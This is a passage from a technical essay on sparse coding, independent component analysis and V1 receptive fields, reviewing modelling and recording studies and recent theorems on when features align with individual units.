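The training set came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. Most of the variance in such images is at low spatial frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness across large areas, so a squared-error cost would give these frequencies too much weight. Olshausen and Field used a filter to even out the variance across frequencies. The filter also removed the highest frequencies to avoid artefacts of the pixel grid.

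They trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, using $\log(1+x^2)$ as the penalty. The functions started out random, were updated after every 100 patches, and became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

Nearly all the learned functions were oriented patterns confined to part of the patch, except for a few low-frequency functions that covered a larger area. Together, the functions covered the range of positions, orientations and spatial frequencies. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), and they were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Olshausen and Field considered both figures reasonably similar to those for simple cells in V1.

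To measure how sparse the coefficients had become, Olshausen and Field compared them with those of the random functions at the start, under the same penalty:

| | Random basis functions | Learned basis functions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a coefficient (bits) | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Kurtosis | 7.0 | 20 |

Kurtosis measures how sharply a distribution peaks and how long its tails are, and is zero for a Gaussian. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

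The random functions in the left-hand column are a useful control. They were subject to the same penalty and inhibited one another wherever they overlapped. Their coefficients already had a kurtosis of 7, although the units represented random patterns. Competition during the response to an image was therefore enough to make activity fairly sparse, but the edge-like patterns appeared only through learning.

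A basis function is the pattern that a unit adds to the reconstruction, and it may differ from the unit's receptive field. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped the receptive fields by presenting a single spot at each position. The receptive fields closely resembled the basis functions but were somewhat more restricted in space. Olshausen and Field attribute most of the difference to the penalty, which makes units more selective.

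### Principal components of natural images

Decorrelation produces very different patterns. When Olshausen and Field used Sanger's rule to learn all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches, the components spread across the whole patch, and the great majority looked like no known cortical receptive field. A few of the first components seemed oriented, but only because they combined a small number of low spatial frequencies.

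Olshausen and Field checked this with noise that matched natural images in strength at each spatial frequency but had random phases. A sharp edge forms only where waves of many frequencies line up, so randomising their phases destroys the edges. The principal components of this noise looked identical to those of the photographs, so the components cannot reflect the presence of edges.

This happens because principal component analysis uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which determine the strength of each frequency but contain no information about how the phases line up. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field illustrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and generated a new picture with similar statistics, but it contained no lines. When they matched the joint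 statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead, short oriented segments appeared, even though these blocks covered a much smaller distance.

### Independent components as a choice of rotation

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained edge detectors with independent component analysis (ICA). Their units are linear, with outputs $u = Wx$, where $x$ is the list of pixel values and each row of $W$ is one unit's filter. The outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1 if

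$$W^T W = \langle x x^T \rangle^{-1}.$$

As with the decorrelating networks described earlier, any rotation of the outputs meets this condition equally well.

Bell and Sejnowski compared three such codes using 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four natural scenes. One was principal component analysis (PCA). Another, zero-phase whitening (ZCA), removes correlations while leaving the spatial arrangement of the image intact. The third was ICA:

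| Code | A typical unit's filter | Mean kurtosis of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | A pattern across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| ZCA | One pixel, with a surround of opposite sign | 4.5 |
| ICA | A localised pattern, usually oriented | 10.04 |

Bell and Sejnowski trained ICA on the ZCA outputs, so the network only had to learn roughly a rotation. The comparison therefore comes close to directly testing how rotation affects single units on natural images. The three codes keep the same information, but only the ICA units resemble edge detectors.

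ICA selects a rotation by passing each output through an S-shaped function, $y_i = 1/(1+e^{-u_i})$, and maximising the joint entropy of the results. From Bell and Sejnowski's learning rule it follows that the weights settle only when

$$\Big\langle \tanh\!\left(\frac{u_i}{2}\right) u_j \Big\rangle = 0 \quad \text{for every pair } i \neq j.$$

Unlike the plain average of $u_i u_j$, this one usually changes under a rotation, because tanh acts on each unit's output separately.

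Each output in this network is just a weighted sum of pixels, so no unit inhibits another while responding to an image. The units interact only during learning, when the change in one unit's weights depends on the outputs of all the others. Bell and Sejnowski also derived an equivalent version with feedback connections between the outputs. Lateral inhibition is therefore one way to compute such a code, but edge detectors can form without it.

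At first the ICA results looked somewhat different from Olshausen and Field's, with filters concentrated at high spatial frequencies, partly because the two teams had prepared their images differently. When Bell and Sejnowski trained their network on Olshausen's filtered photographs, they obtained localised basis functions at several scales, much like his. In 2009 Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland noted in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* that sparse coding is formally equivalent to ICA if reconstruction is perfect and there are no more basis functions than pixels.

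### Edges and the statistics of the images

Lewicki and Olshausen compared how efficiently different sets of basis functions encode images. They used 8 × 8 patches from the same ten photographs as Olshausen and Field, and estimated the minimum number of bits per pixel needed at a fixed precision. As a check, they repeated the comparison on artificial images in which every pixel was independent and had a sparse distribution:

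| Basis functions | Photographs (bits per pixel) | Independent pixels (bits per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from photographs by sparse coding | 4.69 | 7.45 |
| Learned from photographs by ICA | 4.80 | 7.28 |
| Principal components | 5.43 | 5.06 |
| Single pixels | 5.79 | 4.89 |

The edge-like functions were the most efficient for photographs but among the least efficient for images whose pixels were independent, where single pixels did best. Edges are therefore a good code for natural images because of how those images are structured, and a sparse code for other data could require quite different units.

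Researchers have disagreed about the size of the advantage on natural images. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) report in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that some earlier studies found the structure beyond pairwise correlations insignificant, while others found an extra gain of more than 100% for ICA. Lewicki and Olshausen's figures lie between these extremes, with their learned functions needing 14% fewer bits than principal components. The edge-like shape of the learned functions is a much more conspicuous difference between the two codes than this saving.

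### More basis functions than dimensions

A set of basis functions is overcomplete if it contains more functions than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and colleagues explain that filtering leaves a 16 × 16 pixel patch with only about 100 independent dimensions. The 192 functions in the 1996 study were therefore roughly twofold overcomplete. Olshausen and Field examined overcomplete sets further in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

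With an overcomplete set, the same image has many exact descriptions. Imagine a two-dimensional input and three basis functions of length 1, pointing at 0°, 60° and 120°. Adding the functions at 0° and 120° gives exactly the function at 60°. An input at 60° can therefore activate the middle unit alone, the two outer units, or all three:

| Activities of the three units | Cost with $\lvert x\rvert$ | Cost with $x^2$ |
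|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.33, 0.67, 0.33) | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, so the preferred row depends only on the penalty. The absolute-value penalty is lower when only the matching unit is active, while the squared penalty is lower when the activity is spread over all three units. The logarithmic penalty is nearly quadratic for weak activity, so it is lower for the single unit than for this spread only when the input is strong enough.

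In an overcomplete code, the sparsity penalty selects which units are active, so a unit's response is not a simple weighted sum of the pixels. A unit may match part of an image well but stay inactive because another unit matches it better. Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain weak nonlinearities in the responses of simple cells.

Overcompleteness differs from superposition, though both involve more patterns than dimensions. In this example, the three patterns cannot all be at right angles in the two-dimensional input, but each has its own axis in the layer of coefficients. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers apply to language model activations, also assign a larger set of units to patterns in a smaller space.

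Lewicki and Sejnowski argued in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that additional basis functions allow a closer approximation to the distribution of the data. But in Lewicki and Olshausen's comparison, a twofold overcomplete set learned from the photographs needed 6.28 bits per pixel, against 4.69 for the set with no extra functions. They thought this was probably because the model assumes independent coefficients, which becomes less accurate as more functions overlap.

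The number of functions also affects what they represent. In 2009 Olshausen and colleagues trained sets that were 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, and adjusted the penalty so that on average 10%, 5% or 1% of the coefficients were active. A set of 100 functions that was not overcomplete contained the usual localised, oriented patterns. As either the number of functions or the sparseness increased, these gave way to several distinct types. The largest and sparsest set had long ridges, round blobs with no preferred orientation, and gratings. The photographs alone therefore do not determine whether a unit detects an edge or a blob. Rumelhart and Zipser had similarly changed what their units detected by changing the size of a pool.

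Even a large set of basis functions cannot contain a separate one for every possible edge, because position and orientation vary continuously. Olshausen and colleagues note that a feature in an image usually falls between two or more basis functions. Several units then represent it together, much as neighbouring units in a Kohonen map jointly represent a bar whose orientation falls between their preferred orientations. An edge is therefore neuron-aligned only if it matches one of the learned functions.

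### One coefficient for each unit

Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are enough to produce localised, oriented receptive fields. Their conclusion is about which patterns the units learn. The model assigns one pattern to each unit before training, because it defines a unit's activity as the coefficient of one basis function. These patterns start out random, and learning replaces them with edges.

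In ICA, each basis function is assigned to a single unit because the matrix $W$ is invertible, not because of anything learned from the images. The basis functions are the columns of $W^{-1}$, so showing the network one unit's basis function activates only that unit. The same is true of every invertible $W$, including those of PCA and ZCA. ICA differs in that its basis functions look like edges that could occur in the images.

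We can also separate sparseness from alignment by moving the penalty. Suppose that, instead of penalising each unit's activity, the cost penalises fixed mixtures of them:

$$E' = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{(Ra)_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $R$ is a rotation chosen before training. Write $c = Ra$ for the mixtures and rotate the basis functions in the same way. The cost then has exactly its original form, with $c$ in place of $a$. If the constraint on variance also applies to $c$, training on the same photographs can reach the same edges and the same reconstructions, with $c$ as sparse as the original coefficients. But the edges now lie along the axes of $c$, and each unit's activity is a mixture of many edge coefficients. If $R$ mixes all 192 units evenly, an edge that would have given one unit an activity of 1 gives every unit an activity of about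 0.07 in magnitude. The units still inhibit one another in proportion to the overlap of their basis functions, yet none of them is an edge detector.

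## How far recordings from visual cortex support the sparse coding account

Hubel and Wiesel found many V1 neurons with localised, oriented receptive fields. If V1 used a thoroughly rotated code like the one just described, each neuron would instead respond to a mixture of edges scattered across part of the visual field. The axes of single V1 neurons are therefore not arbitrary, and the resemblance between simple cells' receptive fields and Olshausen and Field's basis functions needs an explanation. How close the resemblance is and whether competition between neurons produces it are separate questions.

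### Receptive-field shapes in the macaque

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, mapped simple cells in V1 of anaesthetised macaques. He presented gratings of different orientations, spatial frequencies and phases, and calculated from each cell's spikes how light at each point affected its firing. Even tiny eye movements can spoil such a map, so he discarded 37 of 107 measurements and kept 70. He then fitted each receptive field with a Gabor function:

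$$h(x,y) = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x + \varphi).$$

Here $f$ is the spatial frequency of the stripes, $\varphi$ is their phase, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the widths of the field across and along the stripes. The products $n_x = \sigma_x f$ and $n_y = \sigma_y f$ describe the field's shape regardless of its size. If a light stripe runs through the centre, the neighbouring dark stripe is half a cycle away, and its strength relative to the light one is $\exp(-1/(8n_x^2))$. This is 4% at $n_x = 0.2$, where the field has almost no side stripes, and 61% at $n_x = 0.5$, where it is clearly striped.

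The receptive fields of the monkeys' cells ranged from round blobs to fields with several stripes. Ringach analysed receptive fields from ICA and from a 2001 version of the sparse coding model in the same way, and the great majority of these model fields had more stripes than the real ones. Neither model produced many units with broad orientation tuning, which is common among cells in every layer of macaque V1. The ICA units were also nearly identical apart from their position, orientation and size.

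Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories on this evidence. The predicted shapes depend on the choice of images, how they are filtered, the algorithm and whether the images move. A good match is also less informative for this reason, since some of these choices might have produced it.

### Models with few active units

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the mismatch to the sparseness penalty. Olshausen and Field's penalty keeps activity low on average but allows many units to be weakly active. Rehn and Sommer penalised the number of active units instead:

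$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (x_i - \hat x_i)^2 + \theta N,$$

where $x_i$ and $\hat x_i$ are the original and reconstructed values of input $i$, $N$ is the number of units with non-zero activity and $\theta$ is the cost of each. A unit with activity $a$ can reduce the first term by at most $a^2/2$, so activating it is worthwhile only if $|a|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\theta}$. At the value they used for large patches, $\theta = 0.31$, this threshold is 0.79.

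Rehn and Sommer trained both models with three times as many units as inputs and compared the results with 146 macaque cells from Ringach's recordings. The original model again produced a narrow range of edge detectors. The new one also produced blobs and fields with many stripes, and its range of shapes closely matched that of the macaque cells. In both models, the overlap between two units' receptive fields determined how strongly they competed, though the new model applied this competition through a threshold rather than by subtraction. Rehn and Sommer attribute the greater variety to the small number of active units, which means each unit represents a small, tightly selected sample of images. They chose $\theta$ for each model to bring its shapes as close as possible to the macaque data, so the match was partly a result of this tuning. But the original model was tuned the same way and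 still missed much of the range.

In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) obtained a similar variety with a network called SAILnet, whose learning rules resemble Földiák's. Each connection changes according to its present strength and the activity at its two ends. Olshausen and Field's rule instead uses the reconstruction error, which depends on every unit, and it is unclear how a synapse could obtain that information.

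SAILnet has 1,536 spiking units and represents a patch of 256 pixel values with about 75 spikes, so an average unit fires about once every 20 patches. Its units learned to inhibit each other strongly when their receptive fields overlapped, whereas Olshausen and Field's model includes this relation by definition. The shapes of 299 model fields covered the range of the macaque fields. However, the Gabor fit succeeded for only 116 of the 250 macaque fields in the dataset, so the comparison excluded the other 134.

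Both successful models limit how many units are active, but other constraints may also produce such variety. Zylberberg and colleagues note that a penalty on absolute activity can produce the same kinds of field when there are four times as many units as pixels, although nobody had yet compared those fields quantitatively with recordings.

### Sparseness in awake monkeys

Shape is indirect evidence about sparseness, which physiologists can also measure from firing rates. *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (Vinje and Gallant, 2000) reports recordings from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys watched films that imitated what a neuron would receive as the eyes moved over a photograph. Some films covered only the neuron's receptive field, and others extended up to four times as far. For a film of $n$ frames with response $r_i$ to frame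 $i$, the sparseness of one neuron's responses was

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \left(\sum_i r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

A neuron that responds equally to every frame scores 0, and one that responds to a single frame scores 1. In a long film, a neuron that responds equally to a fraction $q$ of the frames and not at all to the rest scores about $1-q$.

| Width of film relative to receptive field | Mean sparseness of single neurons | Kurtosis of all responses pooled |
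|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 10.2 |

Wider films also made the neurons' responses less alike. When the surroundings significantly changed a response, they suppressed it about 4.5 times as often as they increased it. This fits the idea that inhibition from other neurons makes activity in V1 sparser.

Vinje and Gallant found no significant difference in sparseness when they used sequences of gratings, so the effect does not depend on natural images. Their experiment measured the responses of adult neurons that were already selective, so it cannot show what those neurons would have learned to respond to without inhibition. Von der Malsburg's comparison of trained cells with and without inhibition had the same limitation.

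### Ferrets, rats and active sparsification

Any population of selective neurons will be fairly sparse, so it is hard to tell from a value such as 62% whether the brain has optimised the code for sparseness. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), therefore tested how sparseness changes. If learning optimises sparseness, it should rise as a young animal gains visual experience. If interactions between neurons maintain it, disrupting those interactions should lower it.

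In a sparse coding model, inhibition keeps units with overlapping basis functions from accounting for the same part of an image, and the second prediction follows from this. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections between units in a trained model, more units became active and sparseness fell.

They compared these predictions with recordings from 15 ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Three measures of sparseness all fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. They also gave three adult rats isoflurane, an anaesthetic that at low concentrations seems to disrupt signals within the cortex while leaving most of the visual input intact. All three measures rose as the anaesthesia deepened. Both results were the opposite of what the model predicted.

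Each electrode picked up several neurons, which makes activity look less sparse than it is. Berkes and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between conditions, but their argument holds only if each electrode picked up a similar number of neurons at every age. Anaesthesia also lowered overall firing rates, and subtracting the same amount from every response would raise $S$ without any change in how the neurons interact. But another of their measures also rose, and such a shift does not affect it, so the shift cannot be the whole explanation.

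In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) showed that the first prediction does not hold for every sparse coding model. They trained two SAILnet networks that differed only in their starting conditions. One began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so its activity was very sparse at first and became less sparse during learning. The other began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, and its activity became sparser. Both ended with similar sparseness and V1-like receptive fields. Activity in Olshausen and Field's original model could also become more or less sparse during learning, depending on the initial size of its basis functions.

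The ferret data therefore do not rule out sparse coding, but they also do not support it, because the theory is compatible with either trend. The simulations concern learning, so the result with anaesthetised rats needs a different explanation and remains harder for the theory to account for.

*Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex* (2021) reports that V1 responses became sparser over several days of repeated exposure to the same images. Neurons with weak or moderate responses became less active, while the most active ones changed little. Olshausen and Field's penalty also acts mainly on weak activity. But the animals had already acquired their receptive fields before this change occurred.

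A broader objection is that V1 may have some other purpose. *V1 and information coding* argues that the retina already removes much of the redundancy in visual input, most of which consists of pairwise correlations. V1 represents the same input with many more neurons, which would be a strange way to make the code more efficient.

### How much of V1 the recordings cover

Olshausen and Field themselves thought that most of V1 remained unexplained. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on a chapter he wrote with Field in 2004, estimates how many neurons experiments miss:

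| Reason for missing a neuron | Share of V1 neurons |
|---|---|
| Its electrical impulses are too small to detect | 5–10% |
| It does not seem to respond to visual stimuli | 5–10% |
| It fires too rarely | 50–60% |

Allowing for overlap between these groups, Olshausen considered 40% a generous estimate of how much of the population physiologists had adequately sampled. If only 15% of V1's activity is understood, as the title implies, then models account for a little over a third of what the sampled neurons do.

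Most of the neurons that recordings miss are quiet ones, and a sparse code should have many of these. The recordings may therefore underestimate how sparse and selective V1 is. Földiák describes a similar bias in the search for a neuron's preferred stimulus. An experimenter with limited time moves on if nothing seems to excite the cell, so the most selective cells are the least likely to enter the data.

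The sparse coding model also leaves out much of the circuit. Olshausen cites estimates that the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, provides less than 5% of the excitatory input to the layer of V1 that receives visual signals, and accounts for less than 35% of a V1 neuron's response. In the model, all of a unit's feedforward drive comes from the image.

### Do single V1 neurons respond to one feature?

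A neuron with an oriented receptive field is selective for orientation, but its firing rate also depends on contrast. A faint edge at the preferred orientation can produce the same rate as a strong edge some degrees away, so telling them apart requires other neurons. Many of the cells Ringach recorded responded to a wide range of orientations.

The shape of a receptive field may also fail to reveal whether the axes have been rotated. In independent subspace analysis, units within a group look like edge detectors whichever axes are chosen, because mixing two of them only shifts the stripes. If the axes of V1 neurons were equally arbitrary within such groups, we would expect all phases to be about equally common. Ringach found instead that the phases clustered, with some fields symmetric about their centre and others antisymmetric. Sharply tuned cells were more often antisymmetric. This suggests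 that some axes are preferred, though blob-shaped fields are necessarily symmetric and account for part of the clustering. Earlier studies of cats had found an even spread of phases, so the evidence is mixed.

An edge is also the wrong description for some neurons. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) compared neural network models of macaque V1 neurons. Models whose first stage contained complex shapes learned by sparse coding predicted the neurons' responses much better than models that began with Gabor functions. The improvement was larger for neurons that earlier work had identified as selective for complex patterns. Each of these neurons may still have one preferred pattern, but a Gabor fit would not identify it.

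Experiments in V2, the next visual area, found neurons with more than one preferred orientation. In *Receptive field structure of monkey V2 neurons for encoding orientation contrast* (2002), orientation tuning varied significantly across the receptive field in 21 of 42 neurons. Many of these had separate subregions that preferred different orientations, usually close to a right angle apart. Such a neuron might detect a single feature, like a corner, or it might be polysemantic and respond to two unrelated edges. Testing each edge alone and both together would help distinguish these cases. A corner detector should respond much more strongly to the combination than to either edge alone, while a polysemantic neuron would respond well to each alone.

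Földiák warned that a neuron might have two or more response peaks for quite different combinations of features. Experiments that start from one effective stimulus and simplify it can easily miss a second peak. Testing every stimulus is impossible, since even an 8 × 8 patch with 64 grey levels has $2^{384}$ possible patterns, or more than $10^{100}$. A neuron that responds to only one pattern in an experiment may therefore respond to other, untested patterns. The recordings show that many V1 neurons are selective, but not that each neuron has only one feature.

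### Other explanations for the same receptive fields

Even a perfect match in shape would not show that V1 neurons learned their features by competing. Rao and Ballard (1998), in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, obtained similar fields from a model designed to keep its representation of an image the same when the image shifts. Rehn and Sommer mention another approach, slow feature analysis, which extracts properties that change slowly over time. They suggest comparing such models quantitatively with recordings, since a general resemblance to simple cells does not distinguish them.

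A single unit with a suitable nonlinear Hebbian rule can learn an oriented receptive field from natural images without competing with other units. But several such units learning independently tend to duplicate one another, as units that follow Oja's rule do. In such a model, competition would make the units prefer different edges, but the learning rule and the images would already explain why each unit prefers an edge.

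The wiring of the visual system could also explain why simple cells have elongated receptive fields. Ringach (2004) describes the early proposal that a simple cell receives input from thalamic cells whose receptive fields lie in a row, which would make its own receptive field elongated without any inhibition from other cortical cells. Genes, spontaneous activity before the eyes open, and visual experience could each help establish this arrangement, and the adult receptive field might look the same in every case.

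A direct test would be to change the inhibition between cortical neurons while their receptive fields are forming, then restore it before mapping those fields. If the neurons still became selective for edges but many preferred the same ones, competition would be responsible for the variety in their preferences. If they didn't become selective at all, competition would have a larger role in forming the edge detectors.

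## Which ingredient aligned features with units

Inhibition is much easier to change in an artificial network than in a developing cortex. Later work has separately examined several ingredients that accompanied competition in the older models. Some networks develop selective units without inhibition.

### Data with recoverable axes

ICA shows what the data contribute to the alignment. It treats each input as a mixture of hidden sources, $x = As$, where $s$ lists the strengths of the sources and the columns of $A$ are the basis functions. The task is to recover $A$ and $s$ from $x$ alone. Hyvärinen and colleagues show by counting that correlations are not enough. With $n$ sources, $A$ has $n^2$ unknown entries, but a covariance matrix is symmetric and supplies only $n(n+1)/2$ different numbers. The rotation that decorrelation leaves free remains unknown.

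If the sources are Gaussian, nothing in the data can determine that rotation. The joint density of $n$ independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 is

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s\rVert^2\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the sources gives another set of independent Gaussian variables with exactly the same density. No learning rule could tell the two sets apart, however strongly its units competed.

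The sources are identifiable if they are statistically independent, no more than one of them is Gaussian, and $A$ is invertible. Their order, signs and scales remain arbitrary. One Gaussian source does no harm, because only a rotation that mixes two Gaussian sources would go unnoticed. Non-Gaussian sources are recoverable because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. For two independent sources with variance 1,

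$$\text{kurt}(\cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2) = \cos^4\theta\,\text{kurt}(s_1) + \sin^4\theta\,\text{kurt}(s_2),$$

so mixing two sources of the same kind moves the kurtosis towards zero, its value for a Gaussian. The table compares units that each carry one source with units that mix both sources at 45 degrees. The Laplacian distribution is sparse, with a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

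| Distribution of each source | Kurtosis, aligned | Kurtosis, mixed | Average absolute activity, aligned | Average absolute activity, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

ICA can use the change in kurtosis whether or not the sources are sparse, but a penalty on absolute activity favours the aligned code for Laplacian sources, the mixed code for uniform ones, and neither for Gaussian ones. The units and the penalty are the same in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that, in photographs, the average brightness of an image patch often has a nearly uniform distribution, and that maximising sparseness gives misleading results unless one removes this average first.

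Most other sources in natural images are sparse, partly because contrast varies from place to place. Suppose a source is the product of a Gaussian variable with variance 1 and an independent contrast $d$. When $\langle d^2\rangle = 1$, its kurtosis is $3\,[\langle d^4\rangle - \langle d^2\rangle^2]$. If half the patches are blank and the other half have $d^2 = 2$, the kurtosis is 3, the same as for a Laplacian. But if one value of $d$ scales all the sources in a patch together, their joint density is still the same in every direction. Each unit would then look sparse on any axes, so the data would have no particular axes to recover.

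Identifiable sources also aren't necessarily what a person would call features. In the earlier example, where edges occur one at a time, the independent variables were the rotated ones.

### Non-negative activity and an energy cost

Even when data have recoverable axes, a network needs a rule that acts on each unit's activity separately to align its units with those axes. One such rule is that activity cannot be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that this rule, combined with a penalty on activity, can align units with independent features.

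Their simplest case has two units and two features, $e_1$ and $e_2$. Suppose each feature varies uniformly and independently between −1 and 1, so its variance is 1/3. A unit's activity is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant baseline, and it must never be negative. The energy is the average squared activity, summed over the units. The total variance of the units is fixed, so the energy can't be reduced by silencing them all.

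Consider a unit that computes $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$. Its lowest value is −1.4, when $e_1 = -1$ and $e_2 = 1$, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. Its partner, $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$, needs the same. A unit that carries one feature never falls below −1 and needs a baseline of only 1:

| Code | Baseline of each unit | Energy if activity can be negative | Energy if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per unit | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
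| Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 4.59 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1.41 | 0.67 | 4.67 |

If activity can be negative, the baselines are unnecessary and all three codes incur the same penalty. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, note more generally that a squared penalty is the only activity penalty that rotation leaves unchanged. Non-negativity alone does not select the aligned code either, since every code in the table can satisfy it with a large enough baseline. The preference for the aligned code comes from combining non-negativity with the squared penalty.

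For any number of units and features, let $M_{jk}$ be the weight of feature $k$ on unit $j$. If each feature has variance $\sigma^2$ and ranges from $-a$ to $a$, and the units' total variance is $C$, the lowest possible energy for given weights is

$$\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|.$$

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no unit has weight on more than one feature. Each product in the second term involves two features and a single unit, so no part of that term comes from two units being active together.

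The theorem does not limit how many units carry the same feature. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a unit, each with half the activity, use as much energy as the original. Each copy is selective, but the feature is not neuron-aligned, as with the duplicate edge units described earlier.

Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one linear hidden layer on mixtures of six independent, uniformly distributed features. The units specialised only when training included non-negativity and penalties on both activity and weights. A sparsity penalty did not make them specialise, as the uniform row of the earlier table suggests. It did when each input belonged to only one of six categories.

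A later correction to the paper restricts its more general theorem to units whose activity is a linear function of the features. The counterexample uses four ReLU units. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two features rotated by 45 degrees, and let the units compute

$$\max(u,0),\quad \max(-u,0),\quad \max(v,0),\quad \max(-v,0).$$

A later layer can recover $u$ by subtracting the second unit from the first, and $v$ in the same way. No unit needs a baseline, so the energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with equally large readout weights. Yet every unit responds to both features. Using $e_1$ and $e_2$ in place of $u$ and $v$ gives the same energy, so minimizing energy does not favor the aligned version. When separate units can encode the positive and negative halves of a variable, the preference for particular axes can disappear.

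The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on the same kind of mixture, and the units specialised in every layer. When the researchers cubed the inputs first, units in the early layers remained mixed and only the later layers separated the features.

### The range of the features

Independence is a stronger condition than necessary for features to align with units. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact condition for alignment in linear, non-negative codes that reconstruct their features perfectly, have more units than features, and minimise squared activity and squared weights.

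Subtract the average from each feature and choose its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Write $s_j$ for the result, and let $w$ be the weights of a possible mixed unit. In the cheapest code each unit carries at most one feature if and only if

$$\big(\min\, w\cdot s\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \big(w_j \min s_j\big)^2$$

for every $w$ that combines two or more features. The minima are over the whole dataset. The first term is the squared baseline that the mixed unit would need, and the second accounts for correlations between features. On the right are the squared baselines of separate units with the same weights. If even one $w$ violates the inequality, the cheapest code includes at least some mixed units.

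Three small datasets show how the condition works. In each, all the listed inputs are equally common, and the mixed unit has weights $w = (-1, -1)$:

| Inputs | Left side | Right side | Cheapest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pairs of the values −1, 0 and 1 | 4 | 2 | One feature per unit |
| The same pairs without (1, 1) | 1.28 | 1.53 | Some mixed units |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1 | 2 | Some mixed units |

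The first dataset also passes for every other $w$. Removing one corner changes the result, because the two features then never reach their maximum together and a mixed unit needs a smaller baseline. Dorrell and colleagues show the same change when they delete a single critical point from a larger dataset. They also prove that features separate whenever the data include all the corners, even if the features are correlated.

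The condition can also be stated geometrically. Two uncorrelated features that range from −1 to 1 separate if the smallest convex shape around the data contains the circle of radius 1. The nine pairs form a square, which contains the circle, but the four inputs in the last row form a diamond that doesn't. A perfectly round cloud of data is the borderline case, where every rotation is equally good.

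The last row is the earlier example of vertical and horizontal edges that occur one at a time. A penalty on absolute activity favours the aligned code for these edges. Non-negative linear units with a squared cost favour the code rotated by 45 degrees, which has an energy of 2, over the aligned code, which has an energy of 3. Models often combine sparsity and non-negativity, but on these data the two favour different axes.

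Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in nonlinear networks. In one task, the input was an image with a single bright pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. The hidden units were ReLUs, with penalties on activity and weights. When region and position varied independently, each hidden unit encoded only one of the two. Removing combinations from the corners of the range made the units increasingly encode both. Correlating the two outputs to the same degree while keeping the full range had a smaller effect, as did removing combinations from the middle.

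### Inhibition with and without negative activity

Similarity matching offers a more direct comparison, because it can keep the inhibition and change only the sign restriction. *Structured and Deep Similarity Matching via Structured and Deep Hebbian Networks* (2019) reviews how a network like Földiák's can learn by making its outputs as similar to one another as the inputs are. In its basic form the objective is

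$$\min \sum_{t,t'} \big(x_t\cdot x_{t'} - y_t\cdot y_{t'}\big)^2,$$

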